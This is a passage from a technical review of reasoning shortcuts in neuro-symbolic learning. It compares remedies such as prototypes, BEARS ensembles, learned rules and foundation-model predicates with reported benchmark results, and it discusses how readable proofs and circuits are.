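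Both remedies discourage a network from merging concepts but don't prevent it from swapping them. If a network consistently calls every 3 a 4 and every 4 a 3, the second network can learn to draw a 3 for "4", and the values are as evenly spread as before. Reconstruction also requires the concepts to determine most of what is visible, as they do in an image of a digit on a black background but not in a street scene.

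Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with sums of two even or two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for the digits:

| Added to the model | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
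| Entropy and labels for 4 and 9 | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

None of the first three remedies solved the task for any system when used alone. Entropy and partial labels together worked very well for two of the systems, probably because the labels rule out some swaps and the entropy term stops the remaining digits from merging. Adding reconstruction made little difference. The semantic loss stayed at 35 even with all three remedies, so a remedy that works for one system may not work for another.

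### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

The last row of the table is Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the prototype for a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept depends on how close a new image lies to each prototype:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − z_c′‖²) (over all competing concepts c′)

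where z is the embedding of x and z_c is the prototype for c. If only "4" and "9" compete, and an image lies at a squared distance of 1 from "4" and 3 from "9", it is a 4 with probability 0.88. Training pulls labelled examples towards their own prototypes and uses the rules to learn from the remaining images.

The distances between a picture's embedding and the class prototypes affect how strongly the rules correct the network during training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a dog picture whose embedding lies nearest the "dog" prototype. With the semantic loss, the size of the correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and almost zero for "shark". In an ordinary network with the same loss, it is about 1.0 for each class, whatever the picture resembles.

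Using one labelled image per digit as a prototype raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. An ordinary network first trained on the same ten images and over 150 altered copies of them reached only 55. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 25 to 94, but the ordinary network with early training reached 91. Prototypes had a much larger advantage over early training for handwriting, where examples of one concept vary, than for shapes that look nearly identical.

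The method needs a labelled example of almost every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 when two had none. The theory behind the method assumes that the images of each concept form their own cluster. Under that assumption, one label per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence would.

Street scenes fit that assumption poorly because one image contains many things at once. With 126 labelled driving images, prototypes raised the concept score from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15, and reduced collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The network used many more combinations of concepts, but most of its concepts were still wrong. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on the driving data, including concept supervision and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts.

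### A cache of possible answers

Prototypes still need a logical loss that fits each task. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace it with a stored list of concept assignments that obey the rules. Their system, Soft-PNet, trains in four steps:

1. For a pair of digits labelled 10, look up assignments that give this sum, such as (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7).
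2. Score each assignment by how close the two images lie to the prototypes of its digits.
3. Turn the scores into weights and average the assignments, which gives a target distribution for each digit.
4. Train the network towards those targets, and now and then replace a stored assignment with another that also obeys the rules.

The table compares it with prototypes plus a semantic loss, and with an older version of the same search that has no prototypes. The figures are concept accuracies with one labelled example per concept:

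| Task | Search without prototypes | Prototypes and semantic loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Sudoku with handwritten digits | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5% | 90.3% |

Soft-PNet's main advantage is convenience. It uses the same loss for every task, and a pass through the Sudoku data took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4. Its lead on MNIST-EvenOdd is less certain. Galván-López and colleagues found that the older prototype method's results varied by 17 points between runs and that it sometimes learned shortcuts, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported a score of 98 for the same combination, with almost no variation. Which image is labelled may matter a good deal when there is only one per digit.

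When the task was to decide whether a Sudoku board is valid, removing the prototypes lowered the F1 score from 88.5 to 32.0. Storing only one assignment per board instead of several lowered it to 2.7. By these figures, using a single assignment did more harm, although Galván-López and colleagues call the loss of the prototypes the most damaging change. They have not yet tried the method on driving images, where it would need a stored list that represents the possible scenes well.

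### Differentiable logic programming

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026), Takemura and Inoue try to prevent shortcuts through the way they encode the rules. They write a logic program as a matrix in which each column stands for one statement or its negation. Each network output feeds one particular statement, so the correction for a broken constraint goes straight to the outputs responsible. Takemura and Inoue argue that this pushes the network to commit to definite values.

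In the most convincing test, the network learned digits with no labelled 6s, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9, just as "ravens are black" holds if nothing counts as a raven. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss recognised none of the 6s, Logic Tensor Networks recognised 7.8 per cent, and the matrix method recognised 92.3 per cent. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog based on grammars, reached 97.7 per cent, so the matrix isn't the only way to avoid this problem. When 9 was the missing digit, the matrix method reached 65.6 per cent and DeepStochLog 96.2 per cent.

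The other test started from the four training sums of MNIST-Half and then added more. The table gives digit accuracy, including that of NeurASP, a system built on a logic solver:

| Training sums | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.2% | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With 0 + 2 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

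With the original sums, the matrix method still seems to have learned a shortcut. Both shortcuts in this task misread every 2, 3 and 4, so a model that learned either one could classify at most the 0s and 1s correctly, which make up about 41 per cent of the test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts because it establishes which images show a 2, and the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then identify 3 and 4. The low scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks in the lower rows must therefore have another cause, such as poor training.

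The wording of the rules also affected the results. NeurASP reached 97.4 per cent with rules that spell out which digits make each sum, such as "2 and 3 make 5", but 41.1 per cent with a general rule for addition. The matrix encoding also spells out the digits, which gives the network something close to concept labels. Takemura and Inoue tested only digits and acknowledge that the method may not generalise to more complex problems.

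### Models that report their own ambiguity

When labels are too expensive and the rules can't change, a model can at least indicate which of its concepts the training data leave undetermined. Such a model would be confident about "green light", if the data determine its meaning, and uncertain about "pedestrian" and "red light". This warns an engineer not to rely on the uncertain concepts, though it doesn't correct them.

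Most neuro-symbolic models can't express this uncertainty, because they treat the concepts as independent. In the earlier example, two outputs of 0.5 therefore gave "stop" a probability of only 0.75, and training favoured an arbitrary but confident choice. The table compares those outputs with what a model should express if it is sure that an image shows either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both, and has no evidence for which:

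| Pedestrian | Red light | What the model should express | Two independent outputs of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Probability of "stop"** | | **1** | **0.75** |

According to Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and others proved in 2025 that, for most sets of rules, the independence assumption prevents models from being aware of their shortcuts.

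Designers keep the assumption because it greatly reduces the computation needed for inference. A DeepProbLog program could avoid it here with a single softmax over the four combinations, but a softmax over all combinations of the 21 driving concepts would need about two million outputs.

BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by using an ensemble of separately trained concept extractors. An additional loss term pushes them towards different concept predictions that all fit the labels. On an image of a pedestrian, one extractor might predict only "pedestrian" and another only "red light", each with probability 1. Both concepts mean that the car must stop, so the average probability of "stop" is 1, while the average for each concept is 0.5. If the labels determine what "green light" means, the extractors all give similar predictions for it, and its average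 probability stays close to 0 or 1.

In the published experiments, BEARS was better than other common ways of estimating uncertainty at making several architectures show low confidence in concepts affected by shortcuts. Five to ten extractors were enough, though training that many takes several times as much compute. The extractors must also learn different interpretations of the concepts, because if they all learn the same wrong one, the ensemble will give it high confidence.

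Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues proposed in 2026, need only one extractor. The model starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, using what it has already revealed. In the example, it might first reveal "pedestrian" as true or false with equal probability, then give "red light" the opposite value. Every run ends in "stop", and across many runs each concept is true half the time. Within a single step the concepts are still independent, so the system can reuse existing inference methods. Marconato and colleagues report that these models match or exceed BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data, but they too require more computation than an ordinary extractor.

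Storing combinations of predicate values in the log also makes corrections safer. When a shortcut reported a pedestrian as a red light, an engineer who correctly ruled out the red light made the car drive on. An ensemble split evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" can treat the same correction as evidence and discard the first combination, so the car still stops for the pedestrian. If the log instead stored separate probabilities of 0.5 for the red light and the pedestrian, "stop" would have a probability of only 0.5 after the correction.

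The uncertainty also helps in choosing which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues found that labeling the concepts with the highest BEARS uncertainty fixed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's confidence.

### Predicates from pretrained foundation models

A more radical proposal is to stop training the concept extractor on the task at all. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data, and many can answer questions about images. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model should supply the concepts and an ordinary program should do the reasoning. In the driving system, the model would answer whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light, and the program would apply the rule to those answers.

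Using a pretrained network for the predicates, without training it through the driving rule, removes the cause of reasoning shortcuts. Training then can't reward the network for calling a pedestrian a red light, and the word "pedestrian" already has a meaning from the pretraining data. The network can still make mistakes, but they don't particularly tend to cancel out in the final label, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose them.

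Stein and colleagues compared the best prompted model with the best trained system on five tasks. The prompted model was 39 percentage points more accurate at working out family relationships from text and 15 points more accurate on CLEVR, which asks questions about pictures of simple objects. The trained system was 11 points more accurate at adding five digits, 25 points at evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 points at identifying leaves. The prompted models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the best available, and accuracy generally rose with model size, so the trained system's leads have probably narrowed. Adding slight noise to the handwritten formulas lowered the trained system's accuracy by 21 points and the prompted model's by 6.

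Their debugging example is a CLEVR question that asks for the material of a green cylinder the same size as a yellow metal cube. The system answered "rubber", but the correct answer was "metal". The list of objects passed to the program had the cylinder marked as rubber, so the error was in the perception, not the program. If the foundation model had answered the question directly, there would have been no such list to check. It could have written out its reasoning, but the written steps might not be the ones that produced the answer.

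The example shows how tracing should work, although any neuro-symbolic model with correctly named concepts would allow the same diagnosis. It is also an easy case, because someone already knew the answer was wrong and could see the cylinder.

Stein and colleagues also checked whether the trained systems' advantage came from better concepts. Among the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted model answered incorrectly, Scallop had the right concepts in 14 per cent of cases for CLEVR, 16 per cent for leaves and none for family relationships. Scallop therefore usually reached these right answers through wrong concepts. But the sample includes only questions on which the prompted model failed, so it doesn't measure how good either system's concepts are overall.

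The leaf results are also hard to judge. Most people who looked at the same images disagreed with Scallop about the leaf's shape and edge, but they often disagreed with each other too, and their agreement on texture was barely above chance. The rules for identifying leaves rely on features that a photograph may not show. When those features aren't visible, no extractor can supply them reliably, and a trained one can get the right species only by outputting something other than those features.

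The main objection is that foundation models' concepts may not be good enough. Marconato and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Debole and others, warn that labelling concepts with these models can add a lot of noise to training. They also cite other 2025 work in which the models got even basic concepts wrong. The objection is stronger for specialised concepts, such as the edge of a leaf or a sign of arthritis, than for pedestrians and red lights, which are common in pretraining data. Stein and colleagues accept that specialised fields may need fine-tuning, meaning further training of the foundation model on the task, and that this brings back some of the old risks. If the fine-tuning uses only final labels passed through the rules, it again rewards any concepts that produce those labels.

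A foundation model is also a much larger black box than the network it replaces. The method that traced explanations down to guaranteed sets of pixels already failed on moderately sized convolutional networks. Engineers who take the predicate "pedestrian" from a foundation model therefore still need street images with hand-labeled pedestrians to test the predicate, though not to train it.

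## What happens when the rules are learned too

The shortcuts described so far all arise under correct rules that a person wrote. When a system also learns its rules, errors in the concepts and errors in the rules can cancel out. Suppose the driving network learns to switch its "red light" output on when there is no red light and off when there is one. Under the written rule, the car would then stop at the wrong moments, and training would correct the network. But a learned top layer can use the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or the red-light output is off", which produces the correct label every time.

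This mix-up is harmless once someone notices it, because the model still distinguishes red lights from everything else. Not all mix-ups are harmless, so a theory of learned rules must first provide a way to tell which ones are.

### Concepts and rules as a pair

Bortolotti and colleagues describe every model of this type as a pair (α, β), where α is the network's reading of the true concepts and β is the top layer. Background knowledge fixes β at the correct rules, β*, so only α can go wrong. If training chooses both, a pair fits the data perfectly when

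β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g that occurs in training

A pair has the intended semantics if the concepts are correct up to reordering and renaming, and the top layer undoes both before it applies the correct rules:

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately. For the driving rule, the two concepts can come in either order, and each can be inverted or not. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairs with the intended semantics, including the one with the inverted red light.

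Learned concepts therefore have no names. To name them, someone has to label examples, compare the labels with the network's outputs and choose the matching with the strongest correlations. If the model has the intended semantics, this recovers the names exactly. If one output responds to a mixture of true concepts, no single name is right for it, and a rule that uses it is also hard to interpret.

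A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of learned concepts and rules that reaches the highest possible likelihood even though the concepts, the rules or both lack the intended semantics.

### Subtraction in place of addition

In the main example that Bortolotti and colleagues use, the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The training data contain every pair of two even digits, every pair of two odd digits and every pair with an odd digit first and an even digit second. No training pair has an even digit first and an odd one second. A model can fit these data by outputting 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, then subtracting the second output from the first:

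| First digit | Second digit | In training | Correct label | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Yes | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Yes | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Odd | Even | Yes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Even | Odd | No | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The last answer isn't a valid label. The network and the rule in this solution are both simpler than the intended ones, because the network distinguishes two groups of images instead of ten and the rule needs only one subtraction.

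A written rule would prevent the wrong answer, although the network could still merge the digits. The same network reads both images, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. A model that applies the written rule must therefore give "4, then 3" the same answer as "3, then 4", which was in the training data.

### Counting joint shortcuts

The number of joint shortcuts is the number of pairs (α, β) that fit the training data minus the number with the intended semantics. The driving rule is small enough to count by hand. Suppose the learned top layer assigns "stop" to m of the four possible outputs. The concept extractor must then map an empty road to one of the other 4 − m outputs and each of the three stopping situations to one of the m, which it can do in (4 − m) × m³ ways. There are four such top layers for m = 1, six for m = 2 and four for m = 3, so the total is

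4 × 3 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 27 = 216

Subtracting the eight intended pairs leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

Bortolotti and colleagues used an extended version of the rsbench counting tool to estimate the number of shortcuts for parity with a reduced set of digits. In the largest version they tried, there are about 260,000 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 5 × 10²⁰ with the rule learned. The second figure is inflated because most of these pairs of extractor and rule differ only in what the rule does with outputs that the extractor never produces. Counting pairs that differ only in this way as one leaves about 4 million shortcuts, 16 times as many as with a fixed rule. In the driving example, the same correction reduces the count from 208 to 100.

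The redundant pairs still matter to a person who reads the rules. If the extractor never outputs "pedestrian", training leaves the rules about pedestrians arbitrary, but they still appear in the rulebook beside the rules the system uses.

### When labels are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts of the kind counted above, every model that maximizes the likelihood has the intended semantics. The proof requires the same conditions as the result for fixed rules, including extremality, which many but not all common top layers satisfy.

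Digit addition meets the main condition if the data contain all 100 pairs and the same network reads each digit separately. If that network gave a 3 and a 7 the same output, the top layer would receive the same input for (3, 0) and (7, 0), although their sums differ. The network must therefore give each of the ten digits a different output. Every pair of outputs then occurs in training with its correct sum, which determines the whole addition table. All that remains is to match each output to its digit, which a few labelled images can do.

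The number of joint shortcuts also depends on the choice of concepts. A finer set of concepts tends to allow more shortcuts, but one that is too coarse may not determine the label.

### Given and learned rules compared

The experiments compare DeepProbLog, the only system given the rules, with five models that learned them from final labels alone. The first is a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels, whose top layer has a weight for each pair of digits. The second, Deep Symbolic Learning, learns a truth table and evaluates it with fuzzy logic. Bortolotti and colleagues also built two variants of Deep Symbolic Learning, one that uses probabilities and one that adds a BEARS ensemble. The fifth model is a self-explaining neural network, which uses a second network to assign a score to each concept.

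The table gives F1 scores out of 100. To score the rules, Bortolotti and colleagues matched the true concepts to the learned top layer's outputs, fed them into that layer, and checked the resulting labels.

| Model | Addition: labels | Concepts | Rules | Parity: labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 98 | 99 | – | 99 | 43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
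| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| With probabilities | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| With a BEARS ensemble | 76 | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 36 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 |

On addition, which has no joint shortcuts, two of the models learned the rule perfectly and read nearly every digit correctly. On parity, none of the models did, with all 100 pairs in the data. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning without the ensemble had a concept collapse of 0.80, the value expected from a network that uses only two of the ten digits. In a truth table learned with such a network, four cells affect the training labels and 96 do not. If the 96 are guesses, about 52 of the 100 cells will be right, which is close to the measured rule scores. An engineer who printed the table could not tell from it which four cells the model relies on.

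Bortolotti and colleagues attribute these results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest solution that fits. DeepProbLog's concepts also collapsed, though less, so the written rule didn't remove the bias.

Written rules also did little for the concepts on harder tasks. One task used CLEVR pictures in three classes, defined by rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". All three models tested scored 99 on labels, but DeepProbLog scored only 25 on concepts, and the two models with learned rules scored 19 and 22. Their learned rules scored 1 when given the true concepts, which is far worse than guessing. On the BDD-OIA driving data, DeepProbLog scored 44 on concepts and 69 on labels, while the bottleneck model scored 43 and 62. Writing the rules guarantees that they are right, but these results give little reason to expect better concepts.

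The addition results also show that the guarantee is fragile. The bottleneck model in the table had a small extra entropy term in its loss. Without that term, the model still scored 98 on labels, but its concept score fell to 74 and its rule score to 37. The theorem covers only models that reach the optimum and satisfy extremality, and a label score of 98 is not evidence of either.

### Remedies that stopped working

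For the pairs with an even digit first, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on the incomplete parity data, with and without two kinds of help. These were concept supervision and examples of the rule itself, in which the top layer receives the true digits and learns the label that follows from them.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, even digit first |
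|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 | 1 |
| None | All | 99 | 1 |
| All | None | 97 | 40 |
| All | All | 97 | 97 |

A score of 1 means the model got almost every unfamiliar pair wrong, as expected from the subtraction example. Rule examples alone made no difference. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that rule supervision is ineffective because parity allows shortcuts even when the rule is correct. That can't be the whole reason here, because a top layer applying the correct rule would have answered these pairs as it answered the familiar ones. The rule examples evidently did not make the model apply that rule to its own outputs.

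Concept labels alone were not enough either. They fix what each concept means, but the top layer can still learn any rule that fits the training data. If every red light in the driving data appeared without a green one, and every clear road with a green one, the model could learn "stop unless the light is green" from perfectly labelled concepts. Even with both kinds of help, the learned rule scored only 69 on the unfamiliar pairs, with a standard deviation of 27, so the good label score doesn't mean the rule can be trusted.

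Reconstruction and the entropy term, which were already weak remedies under fixed rules, did not improve concepts or rules on parity, even when used together. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, reduced the merging of concepts but left their meanings wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a more hopeful result, a proof by Goyal and others that a bottleneck model with a penalty favouring sparse solutions can recover the intended concepts from labels.

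### SATNet and the leaked labels

Systems that learn perception and rules together ran into this problem before it was named. SATNet, published in 2019, places a rule-learning layer inside a neural network. The rules are weighted clauses, each of which joins statements with "or", and the layer searches for truth values that maximize the total weight of the satisfied clauses. This is a smoothed form of a standard logic problem called MaxSAT. Gradients can pass through the smoothed version, so training can adjust the clauses and the perception network at the same time.

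SATNet became known for solving visual Sudoku, where the digits are handwritten images. In 2020, Chang and others found that its success depended on leaked labels that identified the digits during training. SATNet had not learned to recognize the digits from solved puzzles, the ability that had made the result impressive. Marconato and colleagues list this study among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. Bizzaro and Daniele write in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) that later work has only partly overcome SATNet's difficulty in learning symbols without such labels.

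### Logic of Hypotheses: leaving part of a rule open

Bizzaro and Daniele's own system lets a person write the part of a rule they know and leave the rest to training. It adds a choice operator to ordinary logic, written as a list in square brackets, from which training selects one option. For example, an engineer who knows that red lights matter but isn't sure what else does could write

```
red_light ∨ [pedestrian, green_light, stop_sign]
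```

A formula without brackets is an ordinary fixed rule. At the other extreme, layers built from choices can learn a whole formula from scratch.

During training, each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and the system replaces a choice between a and b with (w_a ∧ a) ∨ (w_b ∧ b). It computes the weights by subtracting the mean of the two largest raw scores from every score and then applying the sigmoid function. For example, subtraction turns scores of 2, 1 and −1 into 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the sigmoid turns these into weights of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08. Exactly one weight always exceeds 0.5, so exactly one option is always selected.

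The formulas use Gödel's minimum and maximum operators, which have poor gradients, so the system adds random noise to the scores during training. With these operators, rounding every value to true or false before evaluating a formula gives the same answer as rounding the result. Bizzaro and Daniele compare them with product operators using w_a = 0.6, a = 0.7, w_b = 0.4 and b = 0. Gödel's operators give 0.6, which rounds to true, and rounding first also gives true. The product operators give 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to false, so the extracted rule would give a different answer from the model it came from.

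The rules therefore keep the full accuracy of the trained model. On 12 standard tabular datasets, they averaged an F1 score of 85. An earlier rule learner based on the product operators scored 87 before its rules were extracted and 84 afterwards. A decision tree scored 82 and an ordinary neural network 89. The strict rules stayed within two points of the neural network on nine datasets but fell well behind on the other three. They scored 58 to the network's 71 on Connect Four positions, 69 to 82 on chess positions, and 77 to 93 on letters.

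Those datasets have ready-made symbols, but in the harder test the system also had to learn the symbols, from tic-tac-toe boards whose nine cells contained handwritten digits in place of X, O and blank. The only label was whether X had won. Bizzaro and Daniele trained each model 30 times, then checked which images activated each of the network's three outputs and named the outputs accordingly. The best version of their system was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, and in four of its 30 runs it found the correct formula, a list of the eight winning lines. Its template gave it a useful hint by having the same form as the answer, an "or" of "and" clauses.

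The correct formula uses only X, so the network could fit the labels without learning to tell an O from a blank cell. Lossless rounding can't detect when a network gives both the same symbol. It guarantees that the printed rule is the one the model applies to its symbols, whatever inputs trigger them.

### What a written rule is worth

Bizzaro and Daniele also varied the amount of knowledge directly, using 2,048 artificial examples about wildfire risk. A network had to recognise forest and dry vegetation in an image, and the logic combined these with seven known facts, such as wind and recent rain. The true rule required fuel, dryness and a trigger. The system was given the full rule, one part of it, separate lists of candidates for the three parts, or a pool of the three correct parts and 12 plausible but wrong ones. It performed better when it was given more knowledge. With the full rule,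 it learned to recognise forest and dry vegetation accurately from the risk labels alone.

This task suits a written rule unusually well. Forest always counts as fuel, but dry vegetation counts only when there is wind, so the network can learn from calm days which images contain forest. The different rule for ambulances helps separate pedestrians from red lights in a similar way. The ordinary driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so the network still confuses them even though the rule is correct.

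A written rule is most valuable for situations missing from the data. If a car's training images never showed a pedestrian at a green light, a written rule will still make the car stop for one, provided the network detects the pedestrian. A learned rule may not, even if the network recognizes every concept correctly. Writing the rule before training also gives each predicate a name, so an engineer can test each predicate against labelled images.

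All of this assumes that the person writing the rule knows it. An incomplete rule can cause errors, as when a rule that left out stop signs distorted the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian". A learned top layer with a labelled "stop sign" concept could pick up the missing condition from the data. With the choice operator, an engineer can fix the conditions set by traffic law and let the model learn only the ones in doubt, although Bizzaro and Daniele have tried such partial rules only on the artificial wildfire data. For the 200 bird species, where nobody can write the rules, the evidence from parity suggests putting the effort into concept labels and training images that cover unusual combinations of markings.

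## Whether a person can follow the reasoning layer

Even if every predicate matches its name and a person has written correct rules, the reasoning must also be bounded, which is the other condition Marra and colleagues set. The driving rule meets this condition easily because its table has only four rows. A program that adds numbers can soon fail it as the numbers get longer, even if the program is only a few lines long.

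### Program, proof and circuit

Someone who wants to follow DeepProbLog's reasoning can look at the program, at a single proof of an answer, or at the circuit that combines all the proofs of that answer into one probability.

These grow at very different rates. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, 100 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 99 (counting 07 as a two-digit number), and 10ᴺ pairs of N-digit numbers add up to the number written with N nines. Each pair is a separate proof:

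| | Sum of 9 | Sum of 99 | Sum of 999 | N nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | A few lines | The same | The same | The same |
| Proofs | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10ᴺ |
| Digit facts in each proof | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2N |
| Digit pairs in the best circuit | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10N |

Reading all 1,000 proofs for the sum 999 would take almost three hours at ten seconds each. The circuit can be much smaller than the list of proofs. No column in this sum produces a carry, so the circuit can add the probabilities of the ten digit pairs in each column and multiply the three totals. Compilation doesn't always produce such a small circuit, and circuits for other rules can grow exponentially.

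A small circuit can still be hard to read because its parts have no names. The main example in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* is a network of five points, a to e, with a probability for each connection. Two rules define a path:

```
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

There are four routes from a to d, and ProbLog combines them in a script with intermediate results called n1 to n6. A reader has to work out that n2 is true exactly when there is a route from c to d. The software then turns the script into a decision diagram, which may have a very different structure. In a network with a few dozen connections, the same two rules can easily produce a million proofs.

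*Infinite probability computation by cyclic explanation graphs* (2013) describes a more readable way to store many proofs, as formulas that each define one statement in terms of others. For example, there is a path from c to d if c connects directly to d, or if c connects to e and there is a path from e to d. Every proof that passes through c can reuse this formula, and the statement "path from c to d" keeps its name.

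Logic Tensor Networks also compute more than a person writes, since their one-line addition formula covers every combination of digits with the right sum.

### One answer, many proofs

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to show only the most probable proof. This works well when one proof accounts for most of the probability. In the five-point network, the most probable route from a to d has a probability of 0.72, and the exact probability that at least one route exists is 0.831, so this one proof accounts for 87 per cent of the total.

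The other three routes have probabilities of 0.378, 0.32 and 0.168. Together with the first route's probability, these add up to 1.586, so they can't be read as shares of the answer. The second route adds only 0.076 to the answer's probability, because it matters only when the first is missing.

Proofs of a sum don't overlap in this way, since each image shows one digit. If the network is confident, one proof also accounts for most of the answer's probability. Suppose two three-digit numbers add up to 999, and the network gives every correct digit a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. The correct proof then accounts for more than 99 per cent of the answer's probability.

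An uncertain network spreads the probability over several proofs. In an example from *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024), two images can each show a 0, 1 or 2. The network gives these digits probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first image, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the second:

| Sum | Best proof | Its probability | Exact probability of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
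| 1 | 1 + 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 + 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The best proof for a sum of 1 is more probable than the best proof for a sum of 2, but 2 is the more probable sum overall. The best proof for 2 is also probably wrong about the first image. It includes the fact that this image is a 0, but given a sum of 2, the probability of that is only 0.07/0.19, or 37 per cent. People are most likely to want explanations for uncertain cases like this.

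Showing several proofs helps if an answer has few proofs. *Scallop* recommends keeping three to balance running time and detail, and three proofs cover every sum in the table. But if the network considers all ten digits equally likely in every image, three proofs account for only 0.3 per cent of the probability that the sum is 999.

A list of top proofs also doesn't show how much it leaves out. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) describes a way to measure this. Proofs of an answer give a lower bound on its probability, and proofs that the answer is false give an upper bound. For the sum of 2, the best proof gives a lower bound of 0.07. The two most likely pairs with a different sum, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2, have a total probability of 0.63, so the probability of 2 is at most 0.37. An interface that displayed both bounds would show the reader that the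 probability could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.37. The proofs against 2 would also show which other answers were likely.

Another option is to group the proofs. For example, "the digits in every column add up to 9" describes all 1,000 proofs of 999. Someone who knows column addition can see this at once, but a general system would have to discover the pattern.

### What the surveys found

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 studies on whether a person can read the intermediate values that connect the network to the logic, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision:

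| Grade | Intermediate values | Decision process | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hidden | Hidden | 74 |
| Medium-low | Partly readable | Partly readable | 110 |
| Medium | At least one of the two is fully readable | | 3 |
| Medium-high | Readable | Readable | 1 |
| High | None needed, as the network itself works with logical symbols | Readable | 3 |

The two lowest grades contain 96 per cent of the studies. Zhang and Sheng urge caution because adding readable logic leaves the neural network as opaque as before. If the two are only loosely connected, the logic does not explain the network, and their interaction adds complexity. They also cite work arguing that the field lacks a precise theory of how people understand explanations.

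Zhang and Sheng grade perception more strictly than reasoning. They put a system by Marconato and others in the lowest class because its concepts, such as digits, come from the weights of a network, even though they accept that it reasons about those concepts with explicit formulas. DeepProbLog also uses networks for perception and explicit rules for reasoning, so a low grade on this scale would be little evidence of whether people can read its programs.

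Six of the seven studies with a medium grade or better use logical neural networks, in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula. At least two of the three with the highest grade learn from structured facts, such as those in a knowledge base, so they don't have to recognise anything in an image. Zhang and Sheng also graded the systems by reading about their designs, without testing whether people understood them.

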